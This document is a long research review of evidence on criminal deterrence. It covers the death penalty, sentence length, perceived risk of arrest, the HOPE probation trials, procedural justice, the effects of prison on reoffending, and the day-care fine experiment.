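Campaigners sometimes overlook this last point. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know: Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2026) quotes the committee's conclusion accurately, but under a heading which claims that studies "consistently debunk" the idea of deterrence. It also reports that 88 per cent of leading US criminologists did not believe that the death penalty deters murder. That figure reflects expert opinion, but these experts had to rely on the same flawed studies as everyone else.

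The Death Penalty Information Center describes a study done since 2012, in which Oliphant looked at four states that had suspended executions. He used murder rates in similar states to predict what each state's rate would have been without the suspension, and found no increase due to the suspension in any of the four. In Illinois, New Jersey and Washington, murder fell. This is a more careful comparison than one between states that execute people and states that don't. But states that suspend executions may not have been carrying out many, and Oliphant warned that the results may not apply elsewhere. The results make a large deterrent effect in those four states less likely, but they are weak evidence about a state that executes people often.

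### Differences between offences

The meta-analysis whose t-values Entorf described covers penalties of all kinds, from fines to execution. Its full report, *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dölling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009), found the clearest deterrent effects for minor crimes, administrative offences and breaches of informal social norms. It found no sign that the death penalty deters homicide. According to The Death Penalty Project's *Deterrence and the death penalty* (2022), 52 of the 700 studies concerned capital punishment, and 90 per cent of those came from the United States. Much of this research is probably of the kind that the National Research Council found uninformative, and a meta-analysis does not remove the flaws in the studies it combines.

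The pattern for minor offences is easier to believe because it fits the theory. A driver deciding whether to speed has little to gain and often has a job and a licence to lose. The fine also arrives within weeks, so the driver hardly discounts it. A person about to kill someone in a fight is unlikely to be weighing up penalties.

The meta-analysis pooled studies of the certainty of punishment with studies of its severity, so its figures for speeding may reflect policing more than the size of the fine. They therefore don't establish that raising fines would work better than lengthening prison terms.

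### The case for severity

A certain but trivial penalty would deter almost nobody. If the penalty for stealing a car were a one-dollar fine, catching every thief would prevent few thefts. The evidence that police deter crime comes from places where arrest can lead to much worse consequences, so it can't show that certainty would work without severity.

Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, argued that many researchers had missed the effect of severity by using the wrong kind of statistical model. In deterrence theory, the expected punishment is a product:

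expected punishment = chance of arrest × chance of conviction after arrest × sentence

The expected punishment for a crime is the chance of arrest times the chance of conviction times the length of the sentence. With a 40 per cent chance of arrest, a 50 per cent chance of conviction and a ten-year sentence, it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. It is zero if any of the three terms is zero. If one state convicts 20 per cent of its burglars and another 1 per cent, an extra year of sentence adds 0.2 years to the expected punishment in the first state and only 0.01 in the second. But many studies used additive models, which give the extra year the same effect in both states.

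Mendes and McDonald checked 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Thirteen of the 15 additive analyses found no effect of severity, while 15 of the 24 multiplicative analyses found one. They then tried both approaches on the same data, which covered about 30 US states in 1970. An earlier additive analysis of these data had found no effect of sentence length on robbery, burglary or larceny. When Mendes and McDonald used a multiplicative model that still estimated each component separately, longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, but not less larceny.

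They were right about the arithmetic, and some of the older studies that found no effect of severity are weaker than they look. But the new results don't establish that longer sentences deter. High crime may have weakened punishment, rather than weak punishment raising crime, and a single year of data from 30 states can't rule this out. Their preferred measure also can't separate deterrence from incapacitation. In its original form, it is the total prison time served divided by the number of offences. A state that scores high on it has more offenders in prison for each crime, so incapacitation alone would lower its crime rate. The studies of California, Florida and Italy avoid this problem by comparing people who are free.

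Bad prison conditions are a form of severity that discounting does not weaken. An inmate suffers them from the first day, so even an impatient person has reason to fear them. Drago and colleagues cite research by Katz, Levitt and Shustorovich, who used deaths among prisoners to measure how bad prison conditions were. Between 1950 and 1990, US states with harsher prisons had less crime, although the states may have differed in other ways too.

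### Longer sentences and the argument since 2024

Recent changes to sentencing have gone in opposite directions. In November 2024 Californians approved Proposition 36, which lets prosecutors charge a minor theft as a felony if the person has two earlier theft convictions. In England and Wales, where prisons were nearly full, the government began in September 2024 to release many prisoners after 40 per cent of their sentence instead of half. People on both sides often ask whether longer sentences cut crime without separating deterrence from incapacitation. Longer sentences may discourage people from offending, or prevent crime by keeping offenders in prison, and the two effects can differ.

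The Florida data also show an incapacitation effect. Among people arrested just before their eighteenth birthday, about 20 per cent were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10 per cent of those arrested just after it. Lee and McCrary attribute the difference mainly to adult courts keeping people in custody for longer. They concluded that if longer sentences greatly reduce crime, this is probably mainly because offenders are locked up.

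Yearly crime figures make it easy to confuse deterrence with incapacitation, the effect of keeping offenders in custody. In 1998 Levitt compared US states over time and estimated that violent crime by juveniles had an elasticity of −0.40 with respect to punishment. Lee and McCrary point out that a year is long enough for extra time in custody to reduce the number of arrests, so some of the apparent deterrence may have been incapacitation.

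As in Florida, timing can help to separate deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders in prison. Kessler and Levitt studied a Californian law that added time, in some cases five years, to the sentences of serious repeat offenders who would have gone to prison anyway. Some crime rates fell by 4 per cent soon after the change, before anyone could have started serving the added time, so they attributed the fall to deterrence.

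This method will not work as well for Proposition 36. Some of the people the law sends to prison would previously have stayed free or spent only a short time in jail, so incapacitation can begin almost at once. If shoplifting falls, the cause could equally be fear of the new law or the absence of a few prolific thieves. The difference affects the policy's cost, because deterrence saves the expense of imprisoning people, while incapacitation lasts only as long as the state pays to keep them in prison.

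## What people believe about the risk, and how soon punishment follows

A shoplifter in California who has never heard of Proposition 36 may go to prison because of it, but the law cannot deter him. A change in policing or sentencing deters crime only if the actual risk changes, people hear about the change or experience it, they revise their estimate of the risk, and the new estimate affects what they do. Most studies of police numbers and sentence lengths measure only the first and last of these steps. Other researchers have asked people what they think would happen if they broke the law.

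### What people know about the risk

Lance Lochner's *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (2003) uses a US survey that included 4,621 males aged 12 to 16 in 1997. Interviewers asked them each year how likely they were to be arrested if they stole a car. On average, white respondents said 64 per cent, Hispanic respondents 54 per cent and black respondents 52 per cent. By their own accounts, only about one in ten thefts of something worth more than $50 led to an arrest, and official figures for car theft, adjusted for unreported thefts, give a similar rate. Even respondents who had stolen a car put the risk at 40 to 50 per cent.

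Some of this gap may come from how respondents interpreted the question. They may have estimated the chance that a car thief is eventually arrested, which is much higher than the chance of arrest for a single theft. They may also have pictured the theft of a random car, whereas thieves choose cars that are easy to steal.

Overestimating the risk should, if anything, make people more law-abiding. The bigger problem for anyone who wants to reduce crime by raising the risk is that people's beliefs about it differ little between places where it is high and places where it is low. Young men in counties with higher arrest rates for car theft gave somewhat higher estimates, but the relationship halved when Lochner controlled for age and race, and disappeared when he also controlled for living in a metropolitan area. County arrest rates, family background, age, race and test scores together explained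 no more than 3 per cent of the variation in beliefs. Older respondents were no better informed than younger ones.

People probably know even less about penalties, because they can see a patrol car but not a sentencing law, though the evidence on this is less direct. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, report that those who thought punishment would be severe offended less. But sending similar offenders to an institution instead of putting them on probation made no clear difference to their later offending, and neither did a longer stay. Loughran and colleagues suggest that how severe these young people thought punishment would be may have had little to do with how severely they were actually punished.

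Publicity can matter more than enforcement. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* describes a three-year programme of drink-driving patrols in Stockton, California, which made arrest nearly ten times as likely as usual. Crashes involving alcohol fell after the news media reported on the patrols. They rose again when the coverage faded, although the risk of arrest was still high. This timing suggests that drivers didn't know the actual risk, though crash figures don't measure what drivers believed.

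The effect of publicity can also wear off because people learn the real risk of being caught. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler cites research in which a well-publicised crackdown reduced drink-driving only until drivers realised they were still unlikely to get caught.

### The dispute over the missing link

In *Arrested Development*, Pickett and Roche (2016) argued that this mismatch undermines much of the policy advice criminologists give. Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the risk of punishment before offending, and that their idea of the risk is related to the actual risk. Pickett and Roche reported that several studies had tested the second assumption and none had found evidence for it.

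Pickett and Roche mainly criticised Nagin, Solow and Lum's model, in which a thief accepts any risk of arrest below a certain limit. In the earlier example, a patrol deterred the thief by raising the risk above his limit of 15 per cent. If he thinks the risk is 5 per cent both before and after the patrol arrives, the patrol will not deter him. Pickett and Roche wanted criminologists to find out where beliefs about risk come from before giving police forces any more advice on how best to deter offenders.

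Kleck (2016), who had worked on one of the surveys that found no relationship, agreed with them in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*. He pointed out that every study comparing punishment and crime across whole cities or states relies on the same assumption.

In *What We've Got Here Is Failure to Communicate*, Nagin (2016) replied that Pickett and Roche's most important error was to confuse biased beliefs with baseless ones. If everyone believes the risk of arrest is three times the actual risk, then a rise in the actual risk from 10 to 15 per cent raises the perceived risk from 30 to 45 per cent, and deterrence still works. This is a good answer to the finding that people overestimate the risk, but a weaker one to the county comparisons, which tested whether perceived risk is higher where actual risk is higher.

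The dispute therefore depends largely on how those studies measured the actual risk. They used the clearance rate. In *The Policy-to-Perceptions Link in Deterrence*, Pogarsky and Loughran (2016) considered this rate uninformative for deterrence research. As Nagin's model implies, a police force that prevents a lot of theft can still have a low clearance rate. Residents who correctly thought that such a force made theft risky would look misinformed in these studies. Pickett and Roche were not persuaded, and complained in a rejoinder, *A Few Clarifying Comments on Pickett and Roche (2016)*, that Nagin had ignored most of their specific criticisms.

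Lochner's results give some support to both sides. The relationship between young men's beliefs about their chance of arrest and county arrest rates disappeared once he adjusted for living in a metropolitan area. But young men in metropolitan areas thought arrest was less likely, and arrest rates there are lower, so the adjustment may have removed some of the evidence that their beliefs were accurate.

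The patrol experiments also suggest that some offenders notice a change in risk. A thief who sees an officer outside a building can tell that the risk is higher without having any idea of the county's arrest rate. Pickett and Roche's criticism does more to weaken the case for threats that nobody can see, such as better detective work or a longer sentence in the criminal code. That may be one reason why the evidence is stronger for visible police than for either of these.

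### Learning from an arrest or an escape

People revise their estimates of the risk of arrest mainly in response to their own experience. In Lochner's data, young men who committed crimes without being arrested lowered their estimates, while those who were arrested raised them. They also lowered their estimates when a sibling committed crimes, but did not appear to raise them when a sibling was arrested. The arrests of strangers made no difference. These findings are a problem for general deterrence, which depends on people learning from the punishment of others.

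A common model of this process is Bayesian learning, in which people combine new evidence with what they already believe, and firmer beliefs change less. Lochner gives a formula for it. If E is the person's estimate of the risk and V is its variance, a measure of how unsure the person is, then

after an arrest: new estimate = E + V / E

after an undetected offence: new estimate = E − V / (1 − E)

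Suppose a beginner puts the risk of arrest at 40 per cent and holds this belief about as firmly as someone who has seen two arrests in five thefts. E is 0.4 and V is 0.04. An arrest raises the estimate to 50 per cent, and an undetected theft lowers it to 33 per cent. A veteran whose belief rests on 20 arrests in 50 thefts also starts at 40 per cent, but an arrest raises the estimate to only about 41 per cent and an undetected theft lowers it to about 39 per cent.

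Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found the same pattern in the Pathways data. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested for it raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught by 6.3 per cent, compared with what it would have been without the arrest. Experienced offenders changed their estimates less.

An arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, perhaps by slightly less. Loughran and colleagues take the Pathways results as a reason for police to target particular types of crime. But if an arrest for assault raises the perceived risk of theft almost as much as that of assault, targeting should have little advantage.

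Most offences go undetected, so experience usually teaches offenders that crime is safer than they thought. If the beginner in the example commits ten thefts and gets arrested once, their estimate of the risk falls from 40 to 20 per cent. People who start with a very high estimate may never offend, and so never find out that it was too high.

The model also implies that a higher arrest rate takes time to reduce crime. If offenders ignore announcements and learn only from their own arrests, the extra arrests have to happen before anyone's estimate of the risk of arrest rises. Lochner notes that even a temporary increase in arrests could then have a lasting effect.

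### How beliefs affect offending

Loughran and colleagues found that higher perceived risk was linked to less offending among Pathways participants only when they put the risk above about 30 per cent. Between 30 and 90 per cent, offending declined steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it declined much faster.

If the actual chance of arrest for a theft is about 10 per cent, a small increase in that chance would make no difference to a well-informed thief. Deterrence would then depend on people overestimating the risk, which Tyler says legal systems rely on heavily. But the 30 per cent threshold should not be taken too literally, because people give high figures in surveys, and a teenager who answers "30 per cent" may not behave like someone who expects to get caught three times in ten.

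Uncertainty about the risk may also deter people. Loughran and colleagues found that, for crimes committed for money, perceived risk had a stronger effect on people who were less certain of their estimates, at least when those estimates were low. They suggest that police could therefore deter more crime without adding officers, by rotating patrols unpredictably. However, they measured uncertainty by how much a person's estimates varied between crimes, and someone who thinks burglary is risky and shoplifting is safe may be sure about both.

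### Impulse, anger, drink and friends

All of this assumes that people consider the risk before they act. Tyler concludes that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes that express emotion or happen in the heat of the moment. He adds that alcohol and drugs play an important part in whether emotional violence occurs. Someone who throws a punch in a bar may know that assault leads to arrest but not think of it until afterwards.

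Young people may weigh the risk of punishment differently when they are with friends. Loughran and colleagues cite research showing that by age 15, adolescents can reason about risk roughly as well as adults, but that their impulse control and resistance to peer pressure keep developing into early adulthood. A boy might answer questions about risk sensibly in an interview and then steal a car with his friends that evening. His friends will almost certainly admire him immediately if he goes ahead or ridicule him if he backs out, while arrest may come later or not at all.

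The threat of punishment can deter a drunken offense if the person makes an earlier decision while sober. Someone going out to drink can choose to leave the car at home, which may be why publicity about the Stockton patrols reduced crashes. People rarely make such a decision before a bar fight, but an officer at the door can still prevent the fight by stepping in.

### Quick punishment and the HOPE trials

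If offenders are too impatient to care much about the later years of a long sentence, a few days in jail this week might deter them more than a long prison term at some uncertain date. Hawaii tested this idea on people on probation, who stay out of prison as long as they follow rules such as attending appointments and avoiding drugs. According to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys' *HAWAII HOPE Guide*, ordinary probation often involves infrequent drug tests, slow results and no consequences for most violations. When a punishment does come, it may be months or even years in prison.

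Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, began in October 2004. A judge warned participants that every violation would have consequences. After the warning, they took frequent random drug tests and could go to jail for a few days if they failed one or missed an appointment. They then returned to probation. Those who needed drug treatment could get it.

*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the programme in a one-year randomised trial. It reported that HOPE participants spent about as many days in jail for violations as people on ordinary probation, but in shorter, more frequent stays. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which publicises criminological research, lists large improvements on other measures, including 55 per cent fewer new arrests. According to the National Institute of Justice, courts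 sentenced participants to an average of 138 days, compared with 267 for the others.

By 2015 similar programmes had started in 28 US states. Researchers ran a larger randomised trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018) summarises the results. The table compares them with those from Hawaii.

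| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE compared with ordinary probation | Four sites: HOPE | Four sites: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 55% fewer | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 53% fewer | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | – | 28% | 26% |
| Missed appointment | 61% fewer | 30% | 44% |
| Positive drug test | 72% fewer | – | – |

The small differences in arrests, revocations and convictions at the four sites could easily have been due to chance. More HOPE participants broke a rule (89 per cent against 82 per cent), but this may be because closer monitoring detected more violations. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) concluded that such programmes were unlikely to offer better results at lower cost for most moderate- to high-risk probationers.

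Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation. The evaluators judged that the sites generally followed the model closely, and *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports that Hawken's own team gave the sites technical help. The evaluators did not advise against all such programmes, but stressed that HOPE's value depends on what ordinary probation is already like. The prosecutors' account of HOPE's success fits this. If HOPE works by replacing slow and erratic enforcement, it has less to offer a county where enforcement is already reasonably good.

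The programme may also have deterred mainly the behaviour it punished. People who missed an appointment were likely to be jailed quickly, and participants at the four sites missed fewer appointments. But the programme didn't directly raise the chance of arrest for burglary. In Hawaii, new arrests may have fallen because people used drugs less, and this indirect effect could be weaker elsewhere.

Neither trial can isolate the effect of speed, because HOPE changed the speed, certainty and severity of punishment together and added a warning from a judge. Tyler ranks speed as less important than certainty but more important than severity. The HOPE trials offer little support for that ranking, since the programme made punishment fast and nearly certain but did not reduce new arrests at four sites.

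### How well perceived risk predicts compliance

Tyler concludes that the perceived risk of punishment affects whether people obey the law, with perceived certainty mattering most, but that the effects are usually weak. In one study he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Knowing how likely someone thinks punishment is would therefore barely help to predict whether that person uses drugs.

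Figures like this may understate the effect of beliefs, because surveys measure beliefs badly. In Lochner's data, the correlation between people's estimates from one year to the next was only about 0.32. Some people had changed their minds, but many of the differences were probably measurement error, which makes any link with behaviour look weaker than it is. When Lochner used a statistical model that allowed for this error, he found strong deterrent effects. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to treat 5 per cent as the full effect of perceived risk.

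Tyler worries more about authorities who expect too much of threats. When a threat works less well than they expected, they tend to make the penalty harsher, because that costs less than the surveillance needed to raise the chance of detection. He thinks legitimacy, people's belief that an authority has the right to make rules for them, predicts compliance better than fear does.

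## Why people comply without fear, and when punishment increases offending

To compare the effects of legitimacy and fear, Tyler's interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in spring 1984 and asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to get caught, whether they considered the offences wrong, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts, which was the measure of legitimacy. A year later the interviewers called 804 of them again. In his summary for USInfo's *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler ranks moral belief as the strongest influence on compliance and legitimacy second. Both had an effect independent of the perceived risk of punishment.

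Moral belief and legitimacy usually lead people to the same behaviour, as with drunk driving, but they can conflict. In Tyler's example, the Vietnam War, some Americans fought because they thought the government had the right to send them, whatever they thought of the war, while others broke the law because they thought the war was immoral.

### Ability, morality, example and habit

*The People versus Behavioral Science* (Reinders Folmer, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch survey to compare more of the possible reasons for obeying a rule. The survey asked 3,326 people how consistently they kept their distance from others during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table shows how strongly some of their other answers correlated with compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

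| Answer | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|
| Able to keep a distance in practice | 0.66 |
| Morally agrees with the rule | 0.61 |
| Considers the rule effective and proportionate | 0.58 |
| Sees the virus as a threat | 0.51 |
| Sees other people complying | 0.43 |
| Feels a general duty to obey the law | 0.35 |
| Expects punishment for breaking the rule | 0.06 |
| Expects the punishment to be severe | −0.04 |

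Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. Practical ability accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in compliance, and the expected likelihood of punishment for less than 0.5 per cent.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The questions about ability covered the same nine situations as the questions about compliance, and people who hadn't kept their distance had a reason to say they couldn't. Most people thought punishment unlikely, with an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Fear of punishment can't explain much where hardly anyone expects to be punished, so the survey is weak evidence about rules that the police enforce strictly.

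People's ability to follow a rule still plausibly matters, since no threat can make a shop assistant keep her distance in a narrow aisle. Other people's example plausibly matters too. According to *What drives compliance with COVID‐19 measures over time?*, seeing others respect a rule makes people more conscious of their obligation to follow it, and seeing others ignore it does the opposite. But cautious people may also have cautious friends, which would produce the same correlation between people's own compliance and the compliance they see.

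We can't learn much about habit from surveys like this. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at night probably isn't weighing costs and benefits. Kuiper, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *A Network Approach to Compliance*, chose to study pandemic rules partly because the rules were new, whereas people's responses to many other rules have become habitual. Some of those habits may have started with fear and may continue long after people stop thinking about the penalty.

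### Fair treatment and obedience

Tyler's theory also holds that people judge the legitimacy of the police and courts largely by how fairly officers and judges treat them, even when a decision goes against them. Criminologists call such treatment procedural justice. Police who listen to a driver's side of the story, explain the reason for a ticket and remain polite should therefore strengthen the driver's belief in their authority, and the driver should obey the law more often afterwards.

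Many surveys have found that people who think the police act fairly report breaking fewer laws. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, argued that this doesn't establish that fair treatment causes compliance. Someone who often breaks the law has more hostile encounters with the police, and may think the police are unfair as a result. A law-abiding upbringing could make people both trust the police and obey the law. Tyler's second round of interviews helps establish the order of events, but only 291 people in that round had recent personal experience of the police or courts.

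Kuiper and colleagues found a related problem in their survey of 562 people in the Netherlands in April 2020. Expecting fair treatment and feeling obliged to obey the law both correlated with compliance, but neither predicted it once the analysis controlled for other factors such as moral support for the rules, the ability to follow them and impulsiveness. Fair treatment could still increase compliance indirectly, by increasing moral support for the rules, but the survey can't test this.

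Experiments can, in principle, test whether fair treatment by police makes people more likely to obey the law. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Queensland in which police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited drivers to speak. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy during Road Traffic Encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a similar trial in Scotland, which lowered drivers' trust in the officers. Both trials relied on questionnaires, so neither could show whether anyone drove more lawfully afterwards.

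*Reforming the Police through Procedural Justice Training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 120 crime hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each hot spot was randomly assigned either to officers with intensive training in procedural justice or to officers without it. The trained officers treated people more respectfully and made far fewer arrests. Recorded crime in their hot spots fell by 14 per cent relative to the others.

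This trial is the best evidence that fair policing can reduce crime, but it only partly fits the theory. Residents near the trained officers were less likely to think that police harassed people, yet they did not consider the police significantly more legitimate. Crime may have fallen for some other reason, such as a change in how the officers spent their time. The trial still suggests that police can be more polite and make fewer arrests without increasing crime.

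### Thirteen effects of punishment

Lawyers usually credit punishment with three effects on crime: deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, a review by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero (2025), counts at least 13, of which five reduce crime and eight increase it. One large effect can outweigh several small ones, so the count doesn't show whether punishment does more harm than good. The review finds the evidence for many of the 13 mixed and inconclusive.

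An earlier version, *How Punishment Affects Crime* (2024), lists effects beyond the usual three: punishment can socialise people for better or worse, damage the legitimacy of the authorities, make it harder for offenders to obey the law later, or change how they offend.

Incapacitation has the strongest evidence among the effects that reduce crime, and the evidence on visible police supports deterrence. Among the harmful effects, there is relatively good evidence that a criminal record makes it harder to find lawful work. In *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) sent pairs of young men with similar invented backgrounds to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. One man in each pair claimed to have served time for a drug offence. Employers called back 34 per cent of white applicants without a record and 17 per cent of those with one. For black applicants, the figures were 14 and 5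 per cent. The experiment shows that a record hurts job prospects, but it doesn't show how many rejected applicants would turn to crime.

There is also good evidence that some offenders learn from one another in custody. *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2009) compared young people who served time in the same Florida institution at different times, and so with different fellow inmates. Those with a history of burglary, for example, were more likely to commit burglary again if they had been held with more burglars. The effect was largely absent among those with no history of the offence, so custody seems to have reinforced the kinds of crime people already committed more than it taught them new ones.

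Other mechanisms are plausible but harder to test. Kuiper and colleagues note that heavy punishment may lead people to think offending is common, which could weaken the social norm against it. NIJ suggests that time in prison may make people less afraid of going back. Offenders may also change their methods to avoid detection, but this is hard to study because researchers are least likely to observe the changes that work best.

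### Prison and reoffending

People who have been to prison reoffend more often than people who received a fine or probation, but the comparison is misleading because judges send the more serious offenders to prison. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 116 studies, many of which tried to correct for this problem. On average, custody had no effect on reoffending or increased it slightly, compared with punishments outside prison.

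Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight, found significant methodological problems in seven and reinterpreted the results of four. He concluded that imprisoning somewhat fewer people in the United States today would probably not change the total amount of crime outside prison, because the crimes that prison prevents during a sentence roughly equal the extra crimes it causes afterwards. For example, if a year in prison prevents two offences but raises a person's offending by 0.4 offences a year for the next five years, the total is unchanged.

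Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and many newer studies use this to measure the effect of prison. Suppose a strict judge imprisons 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge imprisons 40. The two groups of defendants should be alike on average, so any difference in later offending comes from the judges' decisions. If 50 of every 100 defendants reoffend under the strict judge and 54 do under the lenient one, 20 extra prison sentences have led to four fewer reoffenders. Prison then reduces the chance of reoffending by 4 / 20, or 20 percentage points, for defendants whose sentence depended on the judge. The method doesn't measure the effect on people every judge would imprison.

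*Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) used this method in Norway and found that prison reduced the chance of reoffending within five years by almost 30 percentage points. Most sentences were shorter than a year, so incapacitation can't explain much of the drop. The drop was concentrated among people who had not been working before prison. They took part in more job training and were more likely to find work later. *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration* (Mueller-Smith, 2015) studied courts in Harris County, Texas, and found that prison instead made later offending more frequent and more serious, and reduced employment.

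These results can both be right. A Norwegian prison that trains an unemployed man may leave him better able to earn a living, while a Texan who loses his job and leaves prison with a record is worse off. If so, the Norwegian result is mostly evidence for rehabilitation rather than specific deterrence. But the defendants in the two places also differed, as did the punishments they would otherwise have received, so the studies can't prove that prison conditions caused the different results.

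Good prison conditions may not help if a sentence is very short. Hilde Wermink, quoted by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, thinks that short prison terms leave too little time for rehabilitation but are long enough for people to lose their home, income and social network. This could be a problem for programmes like HOPE that rely on frequent short stays in jail, although new arrests fell sharply in the Hawaii trial and were about the same as under ordinary probation in the later trial at four sites.

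### A fine that increased lateness

A mild penalty can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. When parents arrived after the 4 p.m. closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late, and abolished it 12 weeks later.

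| Period | Late pick-ups a week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups a week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The figures are averages per centre. Each of the six centres had about 34 children, so a typical child went from being collected late about once a month to about once a fortnight.

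A popular explanation is that the fine replaced a moral duty with a price. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time. The fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Abolishing the fine made the extra time free again but didn't restore the sense of duty.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Suppose a parent thought each late pick-up carried a 1 per cent chance of an expulsion that would be as bad as losing 2,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late would be 20 shekels. If the fine convinced the parent that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, that cost would fall to 10 shekels. This explanation fits the rise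 in lateness over several weeks, as parents tested the centres' reaction. It is also consistent with deterrence theory, because the fine made the expected punishment milder.

The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the fine destroyed a moral motive, a larger one might too, but it could still reduce lateness by being too expensive. If parents instead learned from the fine that the centres were lenient, it would not have increased lateness at a centre where parents already knew what to expect. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

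The same researchers repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), with ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family's lateness. At the suggestion of the economist Ariel Rubinstein, they also got the managers' permission for him to call and ask about the study. Lateness rose again when six centres introduced the fine, and rose further when they abolished it. It increased most among the families who had been late most often before the fine. The repeat makes the original result less likely to be a fluke, but it can't show how widely the result applies, because the same team tested the same small fine.

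### Defiance

Lawrence Sherman, who helped run the first hot-spot trial, argued in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) that punishment provokes defiance and further offending when people consider it unfair, have weak ties to the authority or community that punishes them, feel that it condemns them as a person and not just what they did, and refuse to feel ashamed. Someone with close family ties and a respected job might react to the same punishment with shame and stop offending.

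In an experiment on domestic violence in Milwaukee, suspects were randomly assigned to be arrested or warned. Arrest reduced repeat violence among men with jobs and increased it among unemployed men. Men with jobs had more to lose, so simple deterrence can explain why they responded more, but it can't explain why arrest made unemployed men more violent. Paternoster, Brame and colleagues (1997), in *Do Fair Procedures Matter?*, found that the arrested men who thought the police had treated them fairly later committed less violence than those who thought the police had not.

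However, perceived fairness wasn't randomly assigned. A man's quick temper may lead him both to resent the police and to hit his partner again. Sherman (2014), in *Experiments in criminal sanctions*, later acknowledged that researchers still can't predict when punishment will reduce offending and when it will increase it. The theory plausibly explains why punishment sometimes fails, but researchers can't yet use it to predict reliably who will offend more after an arrest.

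### Whether norms depend on punishment

A sceptic could still argue that people follow norms only because punishment backs them. According to van der Weele's *On Sanctions and Signals*, economists in Becker's tradition have usually treated official punishment as the main or only reason people comply. *Internal and external drivers for compliance with the COVID-19 preventive measures* cites a Japanese study in which only about a third of people fully followed all the voluntary measures against the virus. Following every measure fully is a demanding standard, but the finding suggests that many people do not meet it out of goodwill alone.

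Public-goods experiments test the argument directly. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), four strangers each received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each person ended up with 32, but someone who kept all 20 while the others contributed all of theirs got 44.

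Without punishment, contributions fell as the game went on. When players could pay one token to take three away from another group member, contributions rose. This supports the sceptic, since many people apparently stop cooperating when others can exploit them without being punished. But many players punished others even though they would not meet the same people again and had nothing to gain from it, and nobody threatened them for failing to punish. Punishment upheld cooperation only because enough players already cared about the norm to pay to enforce it.

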